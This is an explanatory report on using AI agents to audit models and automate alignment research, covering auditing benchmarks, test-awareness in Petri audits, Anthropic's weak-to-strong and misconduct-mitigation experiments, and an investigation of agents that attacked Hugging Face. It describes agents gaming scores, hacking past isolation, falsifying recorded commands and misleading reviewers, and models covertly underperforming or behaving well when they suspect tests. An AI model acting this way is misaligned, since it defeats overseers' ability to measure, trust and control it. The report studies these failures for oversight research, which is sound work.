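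Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could talk to the model, analyze data and use tools for examining the model's internals. The agent solved the problem in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and having another layer of AI combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

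People did better than the agents, but four teams are too few to say by how much. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. The agents' results are also well over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

Extra compute raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, though it helped less than it might have. If attempts were independent and the combining step always recognized a correct answer, at least one of four attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43), and the system would match that rate. Anthropic used much more compute than one agent needs to reach 42%. If it used more than four agents, then either the agents tended to miss the same things or the combining step sometimes failed to pick out a correct answer.

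One advantage of agents, whatever their success rate, is that researchers can measure that rate far more precisely. They can restart an agent with no memory of the problem as often as they like, whereas a human team can take part in this kind of exercise only once, because afterward its members know the answer. Anthropic's announcement of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives the difficulty of validating human audits as one reason for automating them.

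In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a larger test of this kind with 56 models that have hidden behaviors. Its auditing agent did best with tools that query the model from outside, although tools for examining internals sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behavior. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training a model to resist discovery made auditing even harder. Success rates on planted flaws therefore partly reflect the planting method, and nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has picked up a bad objective by accident.

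Anthropic has also tested a human auditor working with an automated agent. The auditor ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models to identify the saboteurs among them. Anthropic had trained three of the models to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. It concluded that such an audit can catch an overt saboteur. But none of the three had learned to hide its sabotage or evade the audit, so the test was close to the easiest case.

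### Dividing an audit between people and agents

A team can divide an audit between people and an agent instead of giving the agent all of it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for shopping chatbots. They classed each activity as automated, augmented (a person does it with an agent's help) or reserved for people, and settled the division over 15 sessions with three industry practitioners.

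| Activity | Agent's part | Person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the chatbot | Proposes test prompts | Chooses what to test and how to continue |
| Assessing its replies | Flags possible failures | Decides what counts as a failure |
| Reporting | Writes a draft | Revises and submits it |
| Combining reports | Collects findings in a dashboard | Decides which findings need action |

Park and colleagues then had 71 people audit a chatbot both with and without this help. With it, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Individual auditors also tried a wider range of approaches, although the agent's suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

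The help also led auditors to defer to the agent. They often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes, even though they were meant to have the final say. A team that counts such a review as an independent human check will overestimate how much checking it has done. Reviewers may contribute more if they judge some replies before seeing the agent's opinion.

In interviews, four practitioners who would have to act on the findings described other needs. They wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that somebody would have to maintain and test. That work offsets some of the labor the agents save on audits.

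### The price of finding rare failures

Compute has its clearest advantage over labor when a failure is rare. As with repeated attempts to break a safeguard, *n* independent runs reveal a behavior of frequency *p* at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs. Such a failure is worth looking for, since a model that had a million similar conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

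The table compares the cost of these runs at a round $1 each, at the $19 to $34 that Ahlqvist and colleagues report for a more realistic audit, and at one hour of human work each. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

| Frequency of failure | Runs needed | At $1 each | At $19–34 each | At one human hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | $5,700–10,200 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $57,000–102,000 | 1.5 years |
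| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $570,000–1.02 million | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $3 million | $57–102 million | 1,500 years |

If an hour of skilled work costs $100, then 30,000 hours cost $3 million, a hundred times as much as the same search with automated runs at $1 each, which a small nonprofit could afford. The number of people is a bigger obstacle than the money. Covering one behavior in one model would take 15 people a year, or 2.5% of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety.

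The formula also shows that a small test with no failures proves little. If *n* runs produce no failures, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. If a behavior never appears in 362 Petri transcripts, its true rate could still be nearly 1 in 120. Even that limit applies only to the mix of situations in the seeds, most of which give the model no opportunity for the behavior. Anthropic has worked on forecasting rare behaviors from small sets of test data, which could reduce the number of runs needed, but a forecast relies on assumptions about behavior nobody has yet seen.

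Someone also has to recognize the failure when it appears. In 30,000 runs, a failure with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 should occur about three times. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 300 harmless transcripts. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 75 hours to read them. This is far less than 30,000 hours, but it grows in proportion to the number of runs, so ten times as many runs would require 750 hours. To keep human hours fixed, the team needs a judge with a lower false-positive rate or another model to review the flags.

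Missed failures are easier to deal with, as long as the judge misses them at random. If it misses 10% of them, the search needs about 33,000 runs instead of 30,000, and if it misses 44%, the search needs about 54,000. But if the judge always misses a particular kind of failure, the search won't find it however many runs it uses.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

The same distinction applies to every part of an audit. The expected squared error of an average over *n* runs is

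bias² + variance/n

More runs reduce variance, which comes from chance, but not bias, which is systematic error that pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but in only 0.2% of tests because the scenarios are unconvincing. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the standard error of the measured rate from 0.14 to 0.014 percentage points, but the estimate is still 0.8 points too low.

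Gautam and colleagues measured both kinds of error with SimpleAudit, their own tool, which scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. They used eight scenarios in Norwegian, a language with no suitable safety benchmark. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points. Averaging nine runs reduced the gap to 0.9 points, but this understates the error because the nine runs were part of the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average should typically differ from the long-run score by closer to 3 points. That is precise enough to detect large differences between models, and more runs would reduce the error further.

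More runs wouldn't remove the effect that the choice of auditor and judge has on the scores. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, the target model explained 52% of the variation that remained after accounting for the auditor and judge. The corresponding figures were 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the transcripts that GPT-5 had rated as severe failures. Two larger judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 itself did so 4% of the time when it rated the transcripts again. Because GPT-5's ratings were the standard, these figures don't include any failure that GPT-5 consistently overlooks.

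Researchers can reduce some of this error by comparing models with each other. A judge that is too strict with every model will not change their order, so Meridian Labs advises users to look at differences in scores rather than the scores themselves. Gautam and colleagues found that this works fairly well when the judge changes but less well when the auditor changes. Their strongest auditor gave all the safe models similar scores, which hid differences that weaker auditors had shown.

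Developers also use Petri to check whether new training methods have made a model safer, and those checks have the same systematic errors. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and notes that some failures may be too rare for any benchmark to exist.

### Tests that the model can recognize

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced this suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. A model may not act on the suspicion, but if one suspected a test in 90% of runs and always behaved well when it did, only 10% of runs could reveal a failure. The search for a 1-in-10,000 failure would then take 300,000 runs instead of 30,000. This estimate assumes that suspicion occurs at random. If the scenarios most likely to make a model misbehave also look most like tests,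 more runs may never reveal the failure.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more convincing by rewriting seeds by hand and adding a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checking model by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. But a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about how much this unstated awareness had changed.

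Ahlqvist and colleagues used a stricter measure. They showed a copy of the target model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. With standard Petri audits, the copy chose the audit in only 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the model.

Their more realistic version uses extra compute to improve the audits. At each turn, the auditor writes four possible actions and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. Copies of the target then compare the candidates in pairs until one remains. Each turn takes 32 model calls instead of two, so these audits cost about 20 times as much. The share of audits that the model chose as more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to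 6% for GPT-5.5. Compute can therefore reduce a systematic error, but at these rates the stronger models still recognize nearly every audit.

In the more realistic audits, scores for concerning behavior rose for the Claude and Gemini models and fell for GPT-5.5. Standard audits of Sonnet 4.6 often made a harmful purpose obvious, and the model refused. When the same purpose was part of routine work, it complied more often. GPT-5.5's bad scores in the standard audits had come largely from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the realistic audits rarely produced. Because the scores moved in different directions for different models, a team can't correct standard audit scores by adding a fixed margin to each one.

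Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer audits, giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and letting it try several lines of conversation. The worst behavior this uncovered was more severe than in the realistic audits, but the conversations were less convincing. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic of the longer audits passed for real use only 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the realistic method on the same seeds. The researchers recommend longer audits for finding as much bad behavior as possible in today's models, which they think rarely game their tests, and realistic audits where gaming is a serious worry.

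Some of the improvement came from engineering that a team has to do only once. Running the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's figure on coding scenarios from 9% to 21%, although no other model got above 3% this way. Combining the software with repeated criticism and revision worked best for every model and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%.

A target model that helps improve its own audit could try to pass by giving bad advice or choosing the actions that reveal it is a test, and its copies could do the same. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning and expect that researchers could detect it in current and near-future models, but they didn't test for it.

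## AI agents as alignment researchers in two Anthropic experiments

An audit can show that a model lies under pressure or flatters its users, but someone then has to find a way to train the behavior out. Researchers usually propose a method, train a model with it, look at the result and try again. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents ran this whole loop. Both used outcome-gradable problems, meaning research problems where software can score success. The agents could therefore make hundreds of attempts without a person judging each one, and the researchers could score human work the same way.

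### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment dealt with how people could supervise models if those models become more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem now by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may learn the weak model's mistakes, or it may use what it learned in earlier training and end up better than the weak model.

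The standard measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here *weak* is the teacher's test score, *student* is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

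Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where it could form hypotheses, write code, train models and analyze the results. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. They did not have the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and receive a PGR for them.

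Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, and the model usage and experiments cost about $18,000.

The two scores overstate the agents' advantage. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also spent a total of only 112 hours on the problem, assuming eight-hour days. The agents had unlimited feedback from the same test that produced the 0.97, so some of that score may be due to luck or overfitting.

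### Vague directions helped and detailed plans hurt

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight given to different training examples. When Wen and colleagues ran another nine agents without these directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished with a PGR almost three times the human one, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). That is a little below 0.69. Giving each agent a few vague sentences, which take a person very little time to write, therefore raised the final PGR by nearly 0.3.

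More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse, at least in smaller development runs. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, because they moved straight from planning to full-scale training. Without a fixed sequence, agents first ran small, quick experiments to see whether an idea was worth pursuing. Giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also lowered their performance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents wasted compute on them.

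### Where the methods worked

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

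Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's initial prediction, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its original PGR as 0.78 and list another method at 0.93. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the best method would have performed.

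The researchers suspect that the way they asked for the model's first opinion was too simple, so the signal was too weak to correct the labels. They may be right, and a single trial of one idea can't settle the question. But for a developer with a model to release, a high score on a small model only justifies running a larger experiment, which requires more compute and engineers who know the production system.

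### How the agents gamed the score

On the mathematics and code tasks, the agents found ways to score well without solving the research problem. The most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher model and had the student model pick that answer. On the code task, agents ran tests on programs they were supposed to judge only by reading them. Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, and some used the server's feedback to work out a few of the hidden labels.

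Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but they had predicted none of these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The researchers also used the chat task for the main result because it had proved the hardest to game, and kept mathematics and code for testing whether finished methods would transfer.

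### Training away ten kinds of misconduct

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training a small model to stop misbehaving in a particular way. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks already measured. For each one, they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

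A run starts with four agents that survey the literature. Five research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It reads the survey and everyone's results so far, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method, before it has any results.
3. It submits its code to a monitoring model for approval.
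4. It trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and the result goes to all the agents.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the program combines the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that leaves any benchmark where it started scores zero.

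Chen and colleagues used several defenses that the first experiment lacked. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and received only overall scores, so they couldn't work out the answers to individual questions. The code monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the short paper and rejected methods whose description was misleading or incomplete.

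Each failure also had a hidden test that measured the same underlying problem in a different setting. The operating system prevented the agents from reading it. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions planted in the material it is processing. The hidden test for this failure, unlike the visible benchmarks, had the model use tools.

The agents made progress on all ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
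|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
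| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the visible benchmarks and are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The hidden tests are better evidence, and the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on all ten. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misconduct in almost all of the Petri audits, which were not used to choose them.

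The capability check was weaker. Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every method on college-level knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. For a model that gets 70% of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a method could lose nearly 13 points and still pass. Catching a 3-point loss under the same rule would require about 3,600 questions.

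Losses of this size occurred. For all ten failures, the winning method scored lower on following instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking, which closed 96% of the safety gap, lost 10 points on mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. The combined safety score doesn't help a developer decide whether to accept a 10-point loss for these safety gains.

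### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

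But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents got a score after every attempt and usually made more than 150. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction that a first test would have revealed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

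Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, for which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, whereas the 20% is an average of six single attempts. The best human idea closed about 68%, compared with 82% for the agents' main run. That idea was very similar to the agents' winning method, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

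To test human insight more fairly, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents one of the researchers' ideas each as a starting point and let another 30 teams choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate trial on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts.

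This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which different starting directions helped a great deal. The agents in the second experiment ran on a newer model, had a literature survey and worked on problems with many published solutions. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Human direction may still be valuable on problems with fewer published solutions to copy.

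### Cheating in the second experiment

After the runs, a monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one cheating attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a winning method.

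The true rate could be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal when it intends to cheat, though the reasoning of future models may not.

An agent could also do poor work on purpose, which this monitor didn't check for. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. A low score doesn't show whether an agent couldn't do the task or held back. frmsaul proposes a large public benchmark of safety research tasks, partly so that developers can notice when a new model does surprisingly badly.

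### What an hour of research costs

Wen and colleagues put the price of an hour of an agent's work at about $22, including the compute for experiments. Chen and colleagues put it at about $4, but this covers only model usage, not the chips that train and test the small models. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

It would be easy to conclude that agents cut the cost of research by 85% or even 97%. The following illustration applies the $150 rate to the two researchers in the first experiment, assuming eight-hour days:

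| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 112 | 800 |
| Price per hour | $150 | about $22 |
| Total | $16,800 | about $18,000 |
| PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

An agent-hour cost about a seventh as much as a human hour, but the agents worked about seven times as many hours, so the total costs were nearly the same. The first experiment is therefore evidence that the same money buys more output, not that research gets cheaper. The researchers' total would be somewhat higher if it included the cost of their own experiments. It also depends on their actual pay, which may differ from what Chen and colleagues paid people recruited from outside. Neither total includes the time people spent building the tasks and the scoring system.

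A similar estimate for the second experiment favors the agents more. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. Chips add $600 if the agents try 200 methods, each method needs an hour of training and scoring, and an H200 rents for $3 an hour. A full run on one failure then costs roughly $1,600, excluding the literature survey and the monitors. A researcher could spend eight hours on a single idea, which would cost up to $1,200 before any testing. At that price, the agents could produce and test about 200 methods for roughly $400 more than one untested human idea.

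Using compute in place of human labor can also make the work faster. Nine agents running around the clock can do 800 hours of work in under four days, whereas one person would need almost five months. A developer with a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it may care more about speed than price.

### Whether the scarce work is now designing measures

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them. Anthropic says more cautiously that designing such evaluations could become the core bottleneck. The claim holds only if new ideas are no longer scarce and the quality of the evaluations limits how useful the agents' work is.

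The experiments support the first condition fairly well for problems like these. Agents produced more ideas than anyone could try by hand, and in the second experiment the researchers' ideas gave the agents no detectable advantage. Wen and colleagues also report that, in the first experiment, people needed much less time to understand and check the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

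In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the other condition by having one team of agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of the usual set. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It transferred well to the hidden test, but on two other benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimized, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, making the model slightly worse on one of them. The researchers then repeated the trial on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods, and each team made progress on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks they hadn't optimized, the winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model.

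Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the rankings, checking for prompt injection and deception. For prompt injection, a middling method reduced average severity from 8.7 out of 10 in the untrained model to 2.5, and the top-ranked method reduced it only slightly further, to 2.1. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a middling one.

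The benchmarks may have had no more useful information to provide, in which case better measures would help. Or the small models may already have been close to the safest behavior they could learn in 30 minutes of training, in which case better measures alone would change little. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers designing a measure must also anticipate what an agent might sacrifice to improve it. In another trial, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten failures at once. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48%, but a check that the researchers had installed in advance rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Without that check, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring but less helpful model.

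People did much of the work on the measures. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answers were correct and the benchmark provoked the misconduct. If each item takes two minutes, checking the five or so benchmarks for one failure takes a little over eight hours. At $150 an hour, that is about $1,250, compared with $1,600 for the agents' entire run. Even if the agents were free, the combined cost would fall by only a little more than half. This estimate leaves out time spent on benchmarks the researchers rejected and the far greater effort other people put into writing the benchmarks.

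A team can reuse a good benchmark, which spreads the work of building it over many runs. But Chen and colleagues note that researchers must choose benchmarks again for each model, since the old ones are too easy for more capable models. If a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, agents have nothing to optimize.

Running experiments could also become the bottleneck. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour on one chip. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring one method's effect on them might take many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures. The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 also had little to do with a bad measure, since the measure correctly showed that the method hadn't helped.

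A second trial on a production-scale model went better. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The agent tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agent had optimized for the same kind of Petri audit used for the final score, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. A developer would need to resolve both issues before replacing any of its usual training.

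Agents may eventually design the measures as well. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that this will be harder to automate than running experiments, because choosing a measure requires a view of what alignment is, and nothing reliably signals whether that view has improved. He regards better measures as a complement to automated research, so they become more valuable as agents run more of the experiments. In the production function, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two would be below 1, and the measures would limit how much automated research could achieve.

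He also describes a case in which more automated research could do harm. Developers might know more about training a well-behaved model than about measuring good behavior. If so, following their best judgment about training could produce a safer model than letting agents maximize the score on the best available measure.

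## Reading agent logs: the Hugging Face investigation and tests of AI auditors

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments worked toward a score that software could calculate, but there is no such score for finding out what a group of agents did and why. That requires reading their transcripts, which until recently people had to do. Models can now do it at a small fraction of the cost, but their accounts can contain errors that are hard to notice without checking the transcripts.

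### Three investigators and $400,000 of model usage

In July 2026, OpenAI ran the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives an unusually full account of how Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, starting on July 29, and published their findings on August 26. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.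 Their seven questions included what happened in what order, how the agents worked together and why they took part. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI ran its own investigation.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free model usage from OpenAI, the company under investigation. The investigators also needed OpenAI to raise their rate limit, which caps how many tokens a customer can process per minute. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the team repeatedly asked for a higher limit, and OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and, by the last visit, 400 million.

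If the three investigators worked eight-hour days, they spent 144 hours on site, which works out to about $2,800 of model usage per hour. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that time would cost $21,600. Even if all three worked full time for the four weeks from the first visit to publication, their time would cost $72,000. Compute therefore made up roughly 85% to 95% of the combined cost of compute and labor.

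### The same reading done by people

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a Semafor opinion piece, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts to about 10,000 typical novels. At 90,000 words a novel, that is 900 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 60,000 hours, or 30 working years, to read them. Finishing in six eight-hour days would take 1,250 readers, about twice the number of people who work in technical AI safety. At $100 an hour, their wages would total $6 million, 15 times the cost of the model usage.

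This estimate could be too high or too low. Agent logs contain a lot of repetition and machine output that a person would skip, and keyword searches would narrow the reading further. But people would read much of the rest at less than 250 words a minute, because the agents wrote many of their messages as long strings of capitals and abbreviations joined by underscores. The estimate also leaves out the message board, whose surviving contents Hall and Thompson put at 1.2 million file fragments.

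Reading every transcript once would not have answered the questions either. The average transcript is about 690,000 words long, so one person would need more than a working week to read it. After a year or so, when they reached the fiftieth, few readers would remember enough of the first to notice that the agents in the two transcripts had been in contact. A team of 1,250 people, each reading one transcript, would also have difficulty noticing this because no one would have read both.

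Nine hundred million words is about 1.2 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so feeding them to that model once would cost about $9,600. OpenAI's prices differ, but the investigators' $400,000 is about 40 times as much. Each new question can require another pass through the transcripts, the investigators also ran experiments, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts for the last visit. Forty passes would total 48 billion tokens, which would take 20 hours to process at 40 million tokens a minute and two hours at 400 million. At the faster rate, a team with only six days on site could look at a result, change the question and try again more times.

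METR estimated in October 2026 that a longer investigation, lasting two months, would cost over $10 million. Ten investigators paid $150 an hour for two months would cost only about $500,000, so most of the money would presumably go on compute unless the team were very large. Money could then constrain METR more than it has so far, since a single investigation would cost at least twice what METR thought one of its main lines of work could use well in 2026.

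### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators had planned one two-day visit. They returned in early August to ask how OpenAI had constructed the datasets and to run more experiments. They returned again in mid-August because their second report to OpenAI had noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then provided a broader set of transcripts, but the final data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, some of it on other message boards.

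More compute would not have revealed what was in the missing files. Someone had to notice that the data looked incomplete, work out what else should exist and ask OpenAI's staff to find it. The staff did this during their own investigation, so the work also took skilled labor at OpenAI that the team's costs don't include.

Conversations with staff may also have helped Wijk and colleagues interpret the messages. "PHASEONE" appeared throughout them, and the investigators at first thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. Only on the third visit did they learn that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that coordinated much of the work. Without that visit, the published account could have repeated the mistake.

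Some agents had also developed a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, and all the ones they saw were small. The agents had not found a way to edit old records by July 13, when the period under investigation ended. They showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, so a reader could sometimes notice that the recorded command did not match the agent's stated plan. This check would fail against agents that disguised their reasoning too.

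### What the AI analysts got wrong

Wijk and colleagues describe the agents that did most of their analysis as "often-unreliable". The agents sometimes reported differences that did not exist and had trouble with some distinctions that mattered to the investigation. A model that sorted messages by topic was so poor at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

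More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models used for analysis, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one example from Albergotti, an attacking agent used stolen credentials as part of an attempt to fool Hugging Face, and the analyst failed to clearly identify this as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was in fact the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

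GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so in some cases it was judging copies of itself and may have favored them for that reason. Or it may have been persuaded by hundreds of thousands of words of an agent explaining its own actions, and a model from another company might make the same mistake. Using another company's model would help with favoritism, while hiding some of the agent's reasoning from the analyst might help with persuasion. Hall and Thompson have started to study whether models favor others from the same company, but their published results concern accuracy in general.

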